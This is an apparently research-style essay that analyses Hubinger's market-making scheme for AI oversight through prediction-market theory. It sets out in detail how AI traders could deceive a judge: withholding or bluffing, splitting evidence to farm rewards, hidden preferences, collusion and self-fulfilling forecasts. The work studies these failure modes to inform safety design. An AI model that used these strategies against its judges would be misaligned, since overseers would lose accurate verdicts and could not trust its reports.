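Training might teach the predictor to discount a known bias, as the market makers do, but only if the judge sees through the bias, because the predictor learns from the judge's verdicts. Suppose the trader's arguments always make a computer program look 20 percentage points more likely to be dangerous than it is. If the judge recognises the exaggeration, the predictor will learn over many runs to ignore it. If the judge believes it, training would penalise the predictor for ignoring it and teach it to add the 20 points.

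Later copies of the trader come closer to Hanson's informed traders, because a copy gains by rebutting a half-truth if it acts only to maximize its reward. But a copy has no independent source of information, so if the first trader missed something in the code, the copy will probably miss it too.

A copy of the trader is also likely to share its preferences. Hanson's manipulator faces traders who care only about profit and will bet against it. But if training has left the trader with a preference for calling programs safe, every later copy has that preference too, and each will pass up the reward for a correction whenever it values the "safe" answer more. Adding rounds then adds manipulators with the same target, and nobody who gains by opposing them.

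## The case that a better-informed trader will withhold or bluff

Hanson's manipulator wants something besides money, but a trader who wants only money may also mislead the others if it can trade more than once. Chen and colleagues point out in *Gaming Prediction Markets* that ordinary financial markets have this weakness too. An insider without rivals reveals information gradually because that earns more than revealing it all at once. A market scoring rule removes the incentive to mislead or withhold only for a trader who trades once.

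The smallest market in which a trader can withhold or bluff has two traders and three trades. Alice trades, then Bob, then Alice again, and then the operator announces the outcome and pays them. Alice and Bob each hold private evidence. Each knows how the other's evidence relates to the question but hasn't seen that evidence. *Computing Equilibria of Prediction Markets via Persuasion* (Anunrojwong, Chen and colleagues, 2020) treats this as the fundamental case, and proofs about larger markets often start from it.

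Bob trades only once, so he does best by trading honestly. Alice's second trade is the last, so she does best by trading honestly then too. If Bob's trade has revealed his evidence, she can move the price to the probability that all the evidence supports. The operator's total payment depends only on the starting and final prices, so Alice's opening trade doesn't change it. That trade affects only how the total is split, and Alice wants Bob's share to be as small as possible.

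### Two markets with opposite answers

Suppose the market is an LMSR with b = 1 and the price opens at 0.5. Alice and Bob are witnesses who are each right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. If Alice speaks first, she moves the price to 0.8 or 0.2 and expects to earn 0.193. If she leaves the price alone, Bob makes the first trade and she then has to add her evidence to his.

Kong and Schoenebeck (2022), in *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets*, prove a formula for what she can then expect. The average reward for revealing evidence is the amount by which it reduces uncertainty about the outcome, given everything already public. Uncertainty at probability p is

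H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

The uncertainty is 0.693 at the opening price and 0.500 after one witness has spoken, so the first witness earns 0.693 − 0.500 = 0.193. The second witness agrees with the first 68% of the time, which moves the probability to 0.941 (or 0.059) and lowers the uncertainty to 0.224. When they disagree, their reports cancel out and the uncertainty returns to 0.693. The average uncertainty after both have spoken is 0.374, so the second witness earns 0.500 − 0.374 = 0.126 on average. Alice therefore does better by going first.

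She does worse still by bluffing. If her evidence favours yes and she moves the price to 0.2, she expects to lose 0.639 on that trade. Even if Bob believes her completely, she expects to recover only 0.560 by correcting the price afterwards, for a net loss of 0.079.

In the second market, Alice and Bob each see a fair bit (0 or 1), and the answer is yes only if both bits are 1. The price opens at 0.25. An honest Alice moves it to 0.5 if her bit is 1 and to 0 if her bit is 0, earning 0.216 on average. If she waits, Bob trades first in the same way, using his own bit. Half the time he moves the price to 0, and she earns nothing. The other half he moves it to 0.5, and Alice, who now knows the answer, earns log 2, or 0.693. Waiting earns her 0.347 on average.

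| | Two witnesses | Two bits |
|---|---|---|
| Total paid to both traders | 0.319 | 0.562 |
| Alice's share if she speaks first | 0.193 | 0.216 |
| Alice's share if she waits | 0.126 | 0.347 |

A second problem with honesty in the two-bit market is that Alice could exploit Bob if he assumed her first trade was honest. Suppose she has a 0, so the answer is certainly no, but she raises the price to 0.5 and loses 0.405 on the trade. Half the time, Bob has a 1 and concludes that the answer is yes. Even if he cautiously stops at 0.99, Alice earns 4.605 by pushing the price back down to 0. Her average profit is 1.897, compared with 0.288 for an honest trade.

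If Bob understood this, he would not take her trade at face value. Anunrojwong and colleagues show that in equilibrium (where no trader could do better by changing only their own strategy), Alice's first trade amounts to a signal whose reliability Bob knows. He allows for the chance that she is bluffing, so the bluff hides some of her evidence but doesn't fool him on average. However, whatever Alice does, she earns more if Bob is wrong about her habits, because his forecast gets worse and the total payment stays the same. Outright deception therefore earns the most against someone who has misjudged the trader, as a predictor might when a trader does something it never did in training.

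### Substitutes and complements

Chen and colleagues prove general versions of both answers. The first applies when the traders' evidence is independent given the outcome. In their factory example, purchases break independently of one another once the quality of the materials is fixed. While the quality is unknown, though, a breakage suggests poor materials, so a customer whose purchase broke should put the chance that the next one breaks at 9.2% instead of 5.5%. With evidence of this kind, the only equilibrium is for traders to trade honestly at the first opportunity. This holds for any number of traders, even if trading never ends.

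The second applies when the evidence is independent outright. Their example is a market on an election, in which each voter knows their own vote. The votes don't result from the outcome; they produce it. If the number of trades is fixed in advance, honest trading is not an equilibrium. (The theorem assumes that every trader's evidence matters whatever the others hold. The two-bit market falls just outside it, since a 0 makes the other bit irrelevant, but the calculation above leads to the same conclusion.)

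Most evidence fits neither description exactly. In *Informational Substitutes*, Chen and Waggoner (2017) replace the two classes with a broader distinction borrowed from the economics of goods. Pieces of information are substitutes if each is worth less once the other is known, and complements if each is worth more. For a commuter deciding whether to take an umbrella, a barometer reading and a look at the clouds are substitutes. Temperature and dew point are complements, because rain is likely when the two are close together and neither figure is much use alone.

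They prove that traders with substitutes reveal everything immediately in every equilibrium, and that traders with complements delay as long as possible. Jian and Sami have tested predictions of this kind in laboratory markets. The theorems need a strong form of each definition because a trader can reveal part of its evidence, or a deliberately blurred version of it, and the value of those fragments has to fall (or rise) in the same way as the value of the whole. Conversely, if the evidence fails the strong test for substitutes, then for some order of trading, no equilibrium reveals all the information immediately.

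A trader may also reveal some information early and withhold the rest. Kong and Schoenebeck cite their earlier work, in which a trader with one bit of information does best by revealing part of it immediately and the rest at the end.

Whether pieces of evidence are substitutes depends partly on how the market pays, but Chen and Waggoner found that an operator can't, in general, choose a scoring rule that turns any evidence into substitutes. More competition looks like a better remedy. In the extreme case of substitutes, two traders have identical evidence and whichever trades second earns nothing, so both hurry to trade. A second AI model that had read the same million-line program could put the first under that pressure, provided that the operator rewarded the two separately and each acted to increase its own reward.

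All these results assume that the traders know exactly how everyone's evidence relates to everyone else's and to the outcome. This assumption is reasonable for coins and witnesses. With open-ended arguments about a computer program, nobody knows these relationships exactly, and a better-informed trader may understand them much better than the others.

### Which kind arguments are

Some arguments are like the two witnesses. Suppose one engineer records the program's network traffic and another searches the outside server for stolen passwords. Both are looking for evidence of the same leak, so after one reports finding it, the other's report adds less. A trader who has one of these findings should reveal it before someone else reveals the other.

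An argument with several steps is closer to the two-bit market. For example, the program leaks passwords if a function sends them out and the version on sale runs that function. If the two steps are independent and each has an even chance of being true, this is exactly the two-bit market. Either finding is worth 0.216 alone and 0.347 once the other is public, about 60% more.

Rebuttals are usually complements too. The fact that a function runs only in test versions means little to a judge who has never heard of the function, but it becomes valuable once somebody convinces the judge that the function steals passwords. A trader who holds the rebuttal therefore has a reason to save it until an opponent makes the argument, and to say nothing if no opponent does. Saying nothing in that case does no harm if the judge's opinion was already right.

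Long programs and long proofs contain many chains of this kind, and they are also where a human judge most needs help. So the favourable theorem probably applies least often where this sort of oversight would be most useful. It does apply when the trader can find several independent signs of the same fault.

### Whether the information comes out in the end

When Alice knows that her second trade is the last, waiting only delays the release of her information, and the final price still reflects everything. If trading has no fixed end, she has no such deadline. Chen and colleagues prove that when traders hold independent evidence, an endless market has no equilibrium in which all the information comes out after a finite number of trades.

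The price can still get closer and closer to the right value. In 2012, the economist Michael Ostrovsky found that it does so in every equilibrium if the contract is what he called separable. A contract is not separable if the traders could all arrive at the same estimate, whatever evidence each held, when pooling the evidence would give a different one. The two-bit contract is separable because a trader with a 0 knows that it is worthless and a trader with a 1 thinks it might pay, so they can't agree while there is still something to learn.

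Kong and Schoenebeck give an example in which two people fail to combine what they know, even though neither lies or withholds anything on purpose. Alice and Bob each flip a fair coin in private, and the answer is yes if the results differ. Alice's own coin tells her nothing about the answer, so she honestly puts the probability of yes at 0.5, and so does Bob. They agree immediately and have no reason to say anything else, although together they could work out the answer.

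Hubinger's scheme treats a prediction that has stopped moving as a sign that the arguments have run out, but the prediction would also stop moving under false agreement of this kind. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that false agreement can't happen when the traders' evidence is independent given the outcome. In that case, if five traders could each reduce the remaining uncertainty by at most 0.01, all their evidence together could reduce it by at most 0.05. This limit doesn't apply to complements, as in the coin example, where the two people's evidence reduces the uncertainty by 0.693 when combined but not at all separately.

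### Paying less for late trades

Chen and colleagues propose a discounted LMSR, which discourages waiting by reducing the rewards for later trades. Suppose each trade pays three-quarters of what it would have paid one step earlier. If Alice waits for the third trade in the two-bit market, her reward is discounted twice, from 0.347 to 0.195. Trading first earns her 0.216, so she would now prefer that. With a multiplier of 0.8, she would still prefer to wait, because waiting would earn her 0.222.

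This does not make honesty an equilibrium. If Bob still trusted her and stopped at 0.99, an Alice with a 0 would make an average profit of 0.890 by bluffing, compared with 0.288 by being honest. Chen and colleagues prove only that, in every equilibrium of the endless discounted market, the gap between the price and the fully informed price, measured by relative entropy, shrinks towards zero at an exponential rate. The guaranteed speed depends on the discount and on how strongly the pieces of evidence complement each other. If the gap shrank by a fifth with every trade, for instance, about 11% of it would remain after ten trades and about 1% after twenty.

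A steep discount also discourages honest traders who arrive late. With a multiplier of 0.75 per trade, a new discovery at the tenth trade earns 7.5% of what it would have earned at the first, so late traders may not bother to look for one.

A single-step trader is the extreme case of discounting, because it gives later rewards no weight. Hubinger's training scheme requires this kind of trader.

### Splitting the evidence into small pieces

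In Hubinger's scheme, one trader may hold all the evidence, so it has no Bob to mislead. Under an LMSR, such a trader would gain nothing from withholding or bluffing, because its payments would add up to the log of the ratio of the last price to the first, regardless of the prices in between. But Hubinger's scheme rewards the size of each price swing, so swings in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling out.

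Christiano's objection to Grace's scheme therefore applies here too, even if the predictor is perfect. He argued that a liar who plans ahead would split its information into tiny pieces. Suppose the trader knows the answer and the prediction starts at 0.5. If the trader reveals the answer at once, the prediction jumps to 0 or 1 and the trader earns 0.5. Now suppose it instead releases evidence in pieces that each move the prediction by 0.1. A perfect prediction is as likely to rise by 0.1 as to fall by 0.1, so it wanders back and forth before it reaches 0 or 1.

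| Size of each move | Average number of moves | Total reward for swings | Total reward under an LMSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| 0.1 | 25 | 2.5 | 0.693 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 5.0 | 0.693 |
| 0.01 | 2,500 | 25.0 | 0.693 |

A trader that reveals its information in pieces half the size doubles its reward, and only the length of the run limits how much it can earn. If the operator stops after ten rounds, the trader may not have revealed everything, and the judge decides using only the information available by then.

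Hubinger argues in *AI safety via market making* that a single-step trader would have no reason to hold back evidence that pushes the prediction in its chosen direction, so it would reveal all of it at once. Suppose the trader knows four facts that each double the odds of yes and two that each halve them, and that the predictor takes the facts at face value. The prediction starts at 0.5, and all six facts together support 0.8. A single-step trader first presents the four favourable facts, raising the prediction to 0.941, and then presents the other two in the next round, lowering it to 0.8. It earns 0.58 in total, and the judge has heard everything after two rounds. A trader that planned ahead could alternate between the two kinds of fact and earn 0.97 over six rounds.

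So the single-step trader still tells a half-truth in the first round, and the scheme depends on another round to reveal the missing facts.

Hubinger doesn't consider the single-step requirement a drawback of his scheme, because he thinks almost any way of training a safe model will need some limit on planning.

Gho and colleagues use "myopic" differently, to describe agents that can't see past information, and suggest that this prevents long-term scheming. But a trader could forget every earlier argument and still hold something back for later. Such a trader also couldn't rebut its own half-truths, because it wouldn't know it had told them.

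### Can a single-step trader gain by being unpredictable?

A commenter on Hubinger's post described a case in which even a single-step trader might never let the predictor settle on the truth. Someone flips a large number of coins and asks how many came up heads. The predictor and the trader can see all the coins, but the judge can look at only one at a time. The judge answers with the heads seen so far plus half the number of unseen coins.

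Suppose 600 of 1,000 coins are heads, and the transcript has room for ten coins. If the trader reveals coins at random, the best forecast of the judge's verdict is 501, because the judge starts at 500 and ten random coins include six heads on average. Each coin then moves the forecast by 0.4 or 0.6, so the trader keeps earning about 0.5 a round. The trader would earn nothing if the predictor could settle on the true answer and hold it, so the commenter doubted that training would lead to that outcome.

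A trader that picks its best move in each round would show tails rather than choose at random from the pile, because tails would cause the larger swing. But once the predictor expected tails, heads would cause the larger swing, and the trader would switch. The only stable pattern is for the trader to show heads half the time, whatever is in the pile. The predictor then gives an estimate of 500, although it can see 600 heads.

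The short transcript causes part of this problem, so the commenter also considered one long enough to reveal every coin. Hubinger expected the trader to be ready to reveal all the coins and the predictor to give the true answer from the start. The commenter replied that the trader would then earn nothing, but would earn something in every round if it revealed a coin only some of the time and the predictor adapted to that habit.

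Hubinger answered that such a trader is not single-step in his strict sense, because it chooses a habit based on how that habit would have affected the predictor during training. He compared the strict sense to causal decision theory, in which an agent considers only what its choice will cause. He contrasted this with theories in which the agent also considers what its choice implies about other agents' past behaviour. He wants the strict sense because a model that reasons in the second way could be deceptive even if its goal covered only one step.

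That definition rules out the commenter's reasoning, but it doesn't remove every incentive to withhold. Suppose a single coin shows heads, and the judge will answer 1 after seeing it and 0.5 otherwise. The predictor expects the trader to reveal the coin, so it outputs 1. In the last round, where the swing is measured against the verdict, the trader earns nothing by revealing the coin and 0.5 by staying silent, so even a strictly single-step trader prefers silence. The predictor will learn to expect that. In the stable pattern, the trader reveals the coin half the time and the predictor outputs 0.75.

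Extra rounds nearly solve this problem, because each one gives the trader another even chance of revealing the coin. The opening prediction is 0.875 with two rounds and 0.9995 with ten, where the coin stays hidden in only one of 1,024 runs. But this assumes that the run continues after the trader says nothing. If the operator takes silence to mean that the arguments have run out, any round could be the last, and the opening prediction falls back to 0.75. A rule that stops each run at convergence could therefore reward the withholding it is supposed to detect.

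The commenter also asked how anyone would train a trader that is single-step in the strict sense. Hubinger agreed that scoring each round separately doesn't guarantee one, and said that whether his extra checks on the models would work was "still pretty unknown". The commenter thought the scheme fails here, and guessed that even unlimited data and computing power would not bring the predictor to the truth in the coin example.

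## The case that an outside stake defeats honest trading

In 2005 and 2006, GE Energy ran a market in which employees traded on ideas for new technology. The ideas with the highest average price over the last five days won research funding. An employee who hoped to work on an idea had a reason to push up its price, whatever the idea was worth. A trader with this kind of outside stake can profit by misleading people with a single trade, so Hubinger's single-step requirement offers no protection.

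Chen and colleagues study the problem in *Market manipulation with outside incentives*, using an LMSR in which Alice trades once and then Bob trades once. Alice has evidence for or against yes, and an outside stake that pays more the higher the final price is. Bob may have evidence too, but he cares only about his market payment. Both know exactly how large Alice's stake is.

Bob does best by moving the price to whatever he believes after seeing Alice's trade. Alice can therefore raise the final price only by changing what Bob believes about her evidence.

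### When honesty fails

Suppose b is 1 and Bob has no evidence. Alice believes the probability of yes is 0.6 if her evidence is good and 0.3 if it is bad, and the two cases are equally likely. Her stake pays k times the final price.

If Bob takes her trade at face value, an Alice with bad evidence can raise the final price from 0.3 to 0.6 by pretending it is good. That earns her 0.3k outside the market. Inside the market, the lie costs her

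0.3 × log(0.3/0.6) + 0.7 × log(0.7/0.4) = 0.184.

Alice does better by lying if 0.3k is more than 0.184, which means k above about 0.61. Bob then can't take her trades at face value, and honest trading is not an equilibrium. The same rule applies when Bob has evidence of his own, except that Alice's gain is averaged over the evidence he might have.

An operator could restore honest trading by raising b, but in this example b would have to be at least 1.63 times k, so a bigger stake requires a bigger subsidy.

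The threshold is as high as 0.61 because Alice's two possible beliefs are far apart. If they were 0.59 and 0.60, pretending to hold the higher one would cost her only 0.0002, and a k of about 0.02 would be enough to make the lie worthwhile. Halving a small lie halves its benefit but cuts its cost to about a quarter, so a trader with many possible beliefs can nearly always gain by exaggerating slightly.

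### How an interested trader can still be believed

Suppose k is 1. Bob knows that Alice might be lying if she sets the price at 0.6, but he can trust a high enough price. With bad evidence, she can gain at most 0.3 by fooling him, and moving the price to 0.679 costs her that much. With good evidence, the same move costs her 0.014, because 0.679 is much closer to what she believes. Bob then concludes that her evidence is good, moves the price back to 0.6 and earns the 0.014 himself.

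This is a separating equilibrium, a stable pattern of play in which Alice's trade reveals her evidence. The final price is the same as if she had no stake, but when her evidence is good, she has to exaggerate to be believed. This costs her more the larger her stake is.

| k | Price Alice must set to be believed | Cost to Alice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.600 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.679 | 0.014 |
| 2 | 0.805 | 0.112 |
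| 5 | 0.950 | 0.555 |

The price before Bob's trade would badly mislead an operator, since in the last row a price of 0.95 corresponds to a probability of 0.6. The final price is right only because Bob knows about the stake and corrects for it.

Chen and colleagues compare this to Michael Spence's 1973 model of education. Employers in that model can't see which workers are productive, but productive workers find it easier to get an education. A degree can therefore prove that someone is productive even if it taught them nothing. In the same way, producing a high price costs a trader less if they have good evidence for it.

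Separation is possible exactly when Alice would be willing to push the market price at least as high with good evidence as with bad. When k is 1, she would go up to 0.897 with good evidence and 0.679 with bad, so the condition holds. Bob could demand any price between the two as proof that her evidence is good, though at 0.897 giving that proof would use up everything she gains from being believed. Chen and colleagues prove that the condition always holds if Alice's evidence and Bob's are independent, including when Bob has none.

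Honest trading can fail when a lie would fit well with what Bob already knows. In one example, the answer is certainly yes if both traders have good evidence and almost certainly no otherwise, and nearly always one trader's evidence is good and the other's is bad. With k at 1, an Alice with bad evidence is 98% sure that Bob's is good. If she convinces him that hers is good too, the final price rises by 0.96 on average. An Alice with good evidence expects Bob's to be bad, so being believed raises the price by only 0.04. She would pay to move the price as high as 0.66 with bad evidence, but only to 0.12 with good evidence, so she can't prove that her evidence is good by moving the price to any level. A trader would be in a similar position if the judge already had half of the case against a program and a false claim would supply the other half.

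Even when separation is possible, Alice and Bob may not reach it. In the original example with k at 1, suppose Bob treats every price except 0.6 as a sign of bad evidence. Alice then moves the price to 0.6 whenever her evidence is good, and 63% of the time when it is bad. Bob responds to 0.6 by lowering the price to 0.484, and neither can gain by doing anything else. This is a pooling equilibrium, in which Alice's trade at least partly hides her evidence.

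Bob's reasoning there is odd, because an Alice with bad evidence would never pay to move the price above 0.679. If he understood this, an Alice with good evidence would rather pay 0.014 to prove it than accept a final price of 0.484, and the pooling would break down. But pooling can survive even when Bob reasons well. If Alice's evidence were good 96% of the time, Bob would lower a price of 0.6 only to 0.588, and an Alice with good evidence would not think it worth 0.014 to prove it. In the other 4% of cases, her lie would go undetected.

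### When nobody is sure that a stake exists

Now suppose Alice has a stake only some of the time, and Bob knows how often but not when. Chen and colleagues prove that if the stake is large enough to make honest trading fail, no equilibrium reveals all the information. This holds for any nonzero chance of a stake, however small.

An Alice without a stake has no reason to exaggerate, so she moves the price to 0.6 when her evidence is good. If the price reached 0.6 only in that case, Bob would trust it. But an Alice with a stake of k = 1 and bad evidence would then move the price to 0.6 too, because she would gain 0.3 and lose only 0.184. So some trades at 0.6 must be dishonest, and Bob can't tell which.

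The table shows one equilibrium for this example. An Alice with a stake and good evidence still proves that her evidence is good by moving the price to 0.679, while an Alice with a stake and bad evidence imitates an honest Alice who has no stake.

| Chance that Alice has a stake | Final price after a trade at 0.6 | Liar's gain after paying for the lie |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.585 | 0.101 |
| 10% | 0.570 | 0.086 |
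| 25% | 0.525 | 0.041 |
| 50% | 0.484 | 0 |

The final price after a lie should be 0.3. Bob allows for lies correctly on average, but this doesn't help much when Alice is lying. If he thinks outside stakes are rare, he hardly adjusts the price and the liar gets almost everything she wanted, but if he thinks they are common, he gives too little weight to honest traders with good evidence.

In Hanson and Oprea's model, uncertainty about a manipulator's aims makes the price more accurate by attracting traders who do research. Bob can't do such research, because he can't buy Alice's evidence. Prices stayed accurate in a laboratory experiment by Hanson, Oprea and Porter with anonymous manipulators, but half the traders had no outside stake and held information of their own.

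### A model whose aims nobody knows

An AI trader that may have picked up a preference for calling programs safe is much like an Alice who may or may not have a stake. If its trainers think such a preference is unlikely, they will give its claims nearly full weight, so a false claim will do the most damage. Experiments on models' aims might reduce the uncertainty, but the theorem applies as long as there is some chance of a large stake.

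The comparison is loose, partly because Alice's stake is fixed before the market opens, while training shapes a model's preferences. A preference might fade during training if it repeatedly reduces the trader's reward, but it might persist if it rarely does.

The operator of a training scheme can also change the scale of the rewards. In Chen and colleagues' model, the trader does better by being honest if this scale, b, is large enough. But nobody knows how to measure an AI's preferences in units of reward, so the operator can't tell how large b must be. Multiplying every reward by ten might also only make the training updates larger, without strengthening the AI's preference for reward tenfold.

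Another difference is that Alice can only move a price, whereas the trader in Hubinger's scheme writes arguments. If the trader quotes a line of code that the judge can check, its motives don't matter. The theorem is more relevant to claims the judge has to take on trust, such as a claim that nothing else in a million lines sends passwords anywhere.

For claims like that, Hubinger's trader can't prove its good faith as Alice does. Her proof works because a high price costs her more when her evidence is bad, but Hubinger's trader earns the same for a swing of a given size whether its evidence is good or bad. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's version, which settles rewards on the judge's final opinion, would again penalize lies, provided the judge eventually learns the truth.

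### When the decision determines who gets paid

A trader that cares only about its payments can still have an outside stake. Dimitrov and Sami, for example, studied a trader who loses money in one market to mislead another trader, then wins it back from that trader in a related market. The way an operator uses the forecasts can also create an outside stake.

In 1999 Hanson proposed decision markets, in which traders forecast the result of each option a decision maker has. The decision maker then picks an option and cancels the bets on the others. Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that this arrangement can reward lying. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the problem with a company that will invest in solar or wind energy, whichever looks more likely to make a profit.

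The market gives solar a 2/3 chance of a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. If the expert corrects the solar forecast and leaves wind alone, the company picks wind and cancels the bets on solar, so the expert earns nothing for the only new information it had.

Suppose the expert also claims that wind has no chance at all. The company then picks solar and cancels the bets on wind, so the expert loses nothing on the false forecast. Under the quadratic rule, the expert expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast, while the company ends up with the worse investment. The expert prefers solar only because of the payment rule.

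The remedy is to give every option some chance of being chosen and divide each score by that chance. If the company picks solar 5% of the time, it multiplies the solar scores by 20. The expert then expects to earn 2/9 from an honest solar forecast, whatever it says about wind. But one time in 20, the company must actually invest in the option it thinks is worse. The payments also become large, because the expert would win or lose 13.3 on its correction, compared with 2/3 in the ordinary market.

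Chen, Kash and colleagues prove that a decision market can't guarantee honesty without this kind of randomness. A company with only one expert can use a simpler method, which is to ask for a recommendation, always follow it and pay the expert a share of the profit. But neither method is designed for an expert who privately prefers one of the options. An expert with shares in a solar firm might give up a small cut of the profit from wind to get solar chosen.

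*Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) still describes using such markets to make real decisions as a hard problem. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) raises the same problem for AI predictors. A forecast can change the outcome by changing what people do. Asking a model what would happen under each possible action removes that influence, but the model can still steer the choice by misreporting what some actions would lead to.

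Hubinger's scheme normally avoids the problem of cancelled bets, because the judge gives a verdict whatever the company does afterwards. The problem would return if the company saved the judge's time by requesting verdicts only on programs the predictor rated above 0.5. Suppose training assigned the other programs a loss of zero. If the predictor's best estimate for a program was 0.6, its expected loss would be 0.673 for reporting 0.6 and zero for reporting 0.49. The company could remove this advantage by sending the judge a random 5% of the low-rated programs and multiplying their losses by 20.

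### Subtracting the stake from the payment

An operator who knows how much an expert would gain from a decision can deduct that amount from the expert's payment. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, calls such payments compensation rules. In his example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in the park, or in a banquet hall if rain looks likely, and the weather forecaster gets a kickback from the hall's owner.

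Suppose the mayor uses the logarithmic rule with b at $1,000, and moves the ceremony indoors if the forecast chance of rain is at least 0.5. The forecaster believes the chance is 0.4 and would receive a $100 kickback if the ceremony moves indoors. Reporting 0.5 costs the forecaster about $20 on average, much less than the kickback. If the mayor deducts $100 whenever the ceremony moves indoors, the deduction cancels the kickback and the honest forecast pays best again. The forecaster doesn't need to know the mayor's threshold, only that the mayor will make the right deduction for whichever decision follows.

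A good estimate of the kickback is nearly as useful. If the mayor deducts $90, the forecaster still gains $10 by sending the ceremony indoors, but profits from lying only if they already believe the chance of rain is at least about 0.43. Lies that close to the threshold do little harm because the mayor is almost indifferent between the two venues. With b at $10,000, the forecaster would lie only if they believed the chance was above about 0.48. Boutilier proves more generally that if the operator knows each of the expert's possible gains to within δ, the incentive to lie is never more than 2δ, and that a steeper scoring rule limits how far the expert's report will stray from the truth.

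The forecaster might also refuse to give a forecast. If the mayor seems likely to choose the hall anyway, the forecaster can keep the whole kickback by staying silent, so the mayor may have to pay up to the value of the kickback to get an answer. In a market, the operator may need to offer this payment to every trader. Boutilier finds that the subsidy then grows in proportion to the number of traders, unlike that of an ordinary market scoring rule. Employers can avoid the expense by requiring their staff to forecast, and trainers can likewise make a model give a forecast.

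But trainers don't know whether the model has a stake, and compensation rules work badly in that case. Suppose the mayor thinks the kickback could be either $100 or nothing, and as a precaution deducts $50 whenever the ceremony moves indoors. A forecaster with the kickback still gains $50 from a move indoors, while one without it loses $50 and would forecast dry weather even when the chance of rain was 0.65. In training, a deduction for a preference the model didn't have would reward it for favoring the opposite outcome.

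## The case that the verdict itself can be moved

In the cases so far, traders who misled people profited through a later trade or an outside stake. When a market settles on a judge's opinion, a trader needs neither, because the arguments that move the market also help determine that opinion. In a market on flu admissions, by contrast, arguments can't change the number of admissions, so the traders who were right get paid when the season ends.

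A judge who can be misled changes what a well-informed trader should do. Suppose a market using the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), with b = 1, prices the claim that a program leaks passwords at 0.5. One trader has found out that the program doesn't leak them, but expects the judge to believe a false argument and finish at 0.90. Moving the price to 0.10, in line with the truth, would lose the trader 1.390, while moving it to 0.90 would earn 0.368. An informed trader who can't change the judge's mind therefore profits here by betting on the same side as a manipulator, whereas Hanson expects informed traders to profit by betting against one.

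Training has the same weakness, because it scores the predictor only against the verdict. If the prediction and the verdict are both 0.90, the loss is the same whether or not the program leaks. A prediction can therefore be stable and match the verdict even when the judge is wrong.

### When the traders also vote

Chakraborty and Das model an extreme case, in which the traders decide the outcome themselves. Alice and Bob each have a private signal, 0 or 1, about something such as the quality of a university course. Alice trades, Bob may or may not trade, and then both vote 0 or 1. The contract pays the average vote, so it is worth 0, 0.5 or 1. Alice always votes for whatever earns her the most. Bob does the same if he has traded, and otherwise votes according to his signal.

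The worked example uses the quadratic rule, under which a forecast's loss is the square of its distance from the outcome. The price starts at 0.5, and a trader who moves it receives the old price's loss minus the new price's loss.

If Alice raises the price, she earns more when the average vote is high, so she will vote 1 whatever her signal was. Bob can work this out from the price. He then controls the outcome, because voting 1 makes the average 1 and voting 0 makes it 0.5. Before he votes, he can move the price to exactly the average he plans to produce, so he prefers whichever average is further from the price Alice left.

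| Alice's price | Bob's profit if he votes 1 | Bob's profit if he votes 0 | Outcome | Alice's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.0900 | 0.0400 | 1 | 0.1600 |
| 0.75 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 1 | 0.1875 |
| 0.80 | 0.0400 | 0.0900 | 0.5 | −0.0900 |

If Alice knows that Bob will trade, her best price is 0.75, the highest at which he will still vote with her. He is indifferent at that price, and in equilibrium he votes with her. Bob moves the price to 1, both vote 1, and the operator pays out 0.25, of which Alice gets 75% and Bob 25%. Under the logarithmic rule, Alice would stop at 0.8 and get about 68% of the payout.

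Alice and Bob don't have to agree on this beforehand, because Bob can learn all he needs to know from Alice's price. His signal has no effect on the result, and hers affects it only because she uses it to judge which side his signal more probably favours, then picks that side. The final price predicts the vote perfectly but gives very little information about the course.

The price is more informative if Bob will probably stay out. Say Alice thinks there is a 25% chance that Bob's signal is 0. If she were sure he wouldn't trade, she would expect an average vote of 0.875 and move the price there. But if he did trade, he would vote 0 and she would lose money. Chakraborty and Das calculate that her price matches the expected vote only if the probability that Bob stays out is above about 0.954.

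If the probability that Bob stays out is 0.90, Alice expects to earn 0.131 by choosing a price of 0.75 and 0.114 by choosing the price that matches the expected vote. She therefore chooses 0.75, and if Bob does stay out, the market closes there although the expected vote is 0.875. In this example, a one-in-ten chance that the other voter is also a trader is enough to make the price an inaccurate forecast of the vote.

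Real traders may not behave like this. *Instructor Rating Markets* (Chakraborty, Das and colleagues, 2012) found little evidence that students who rated their instructors tried to manipulate the payouts of markets on those ratings. Chakraborty and colleagues later reported that more than 200 students had taken part in markets for ten classes. But a single student presumably had much less influence over a rating than Alice or Bob has over the vote.

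Like a Bob who stays out of the market, the judge in Hubinger's scheme earns nothing from it. But the judge's verdict depends on what the trader chooses to show, whereas that Bob votes on his own evidence. If an operator paid several AI traders through an LMSR that opened at 0.5 and settled on the verdict, their combined payment would be zero for a verdict of 0.5, 0.368 for 0.90 and 0.693 for certainty. They would all gain from making the judge certain of either answer. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh likewise warn that any fixed number of AI agents might collude to raise their total reward.

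### Forecasts that change what they predict

A predictor makes no arguments, but its forecast can still influence the verdict, because the trader chooses its arguments in response.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study forecasts that affect their own outcomes. They count a forecast as honest if it equals the probability of the event after people have reacted to the forecast. In one of their examples, a newspaper publishes an AI's forecast of a bank run, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. The honest forecasts are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The table compares them with a dishonest one under the quadratic scoring rule.

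| Published forecast | Chance of a run after publication | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.090 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.240 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.090 |
| 1.0 | 0.946 | 0.054 |

An AI that only minimised its expected loss would announce that a bank run was certain, which would make one very likely. It could instead have honestly announced a probability of 0.1, and the bank would probably have survived.

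Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations in which the best-scoring forecast is dishonest, even when exactly one honest forecast exists. If a predictor may choose only among honest forecasts of a yes-or-no event, its best choice is always the one that gives the event the highest or lowest probability. A strictly proper rule rewards confidence that turns out to be justified, so a predictor that can influence the event has a reason to make it more predictable.

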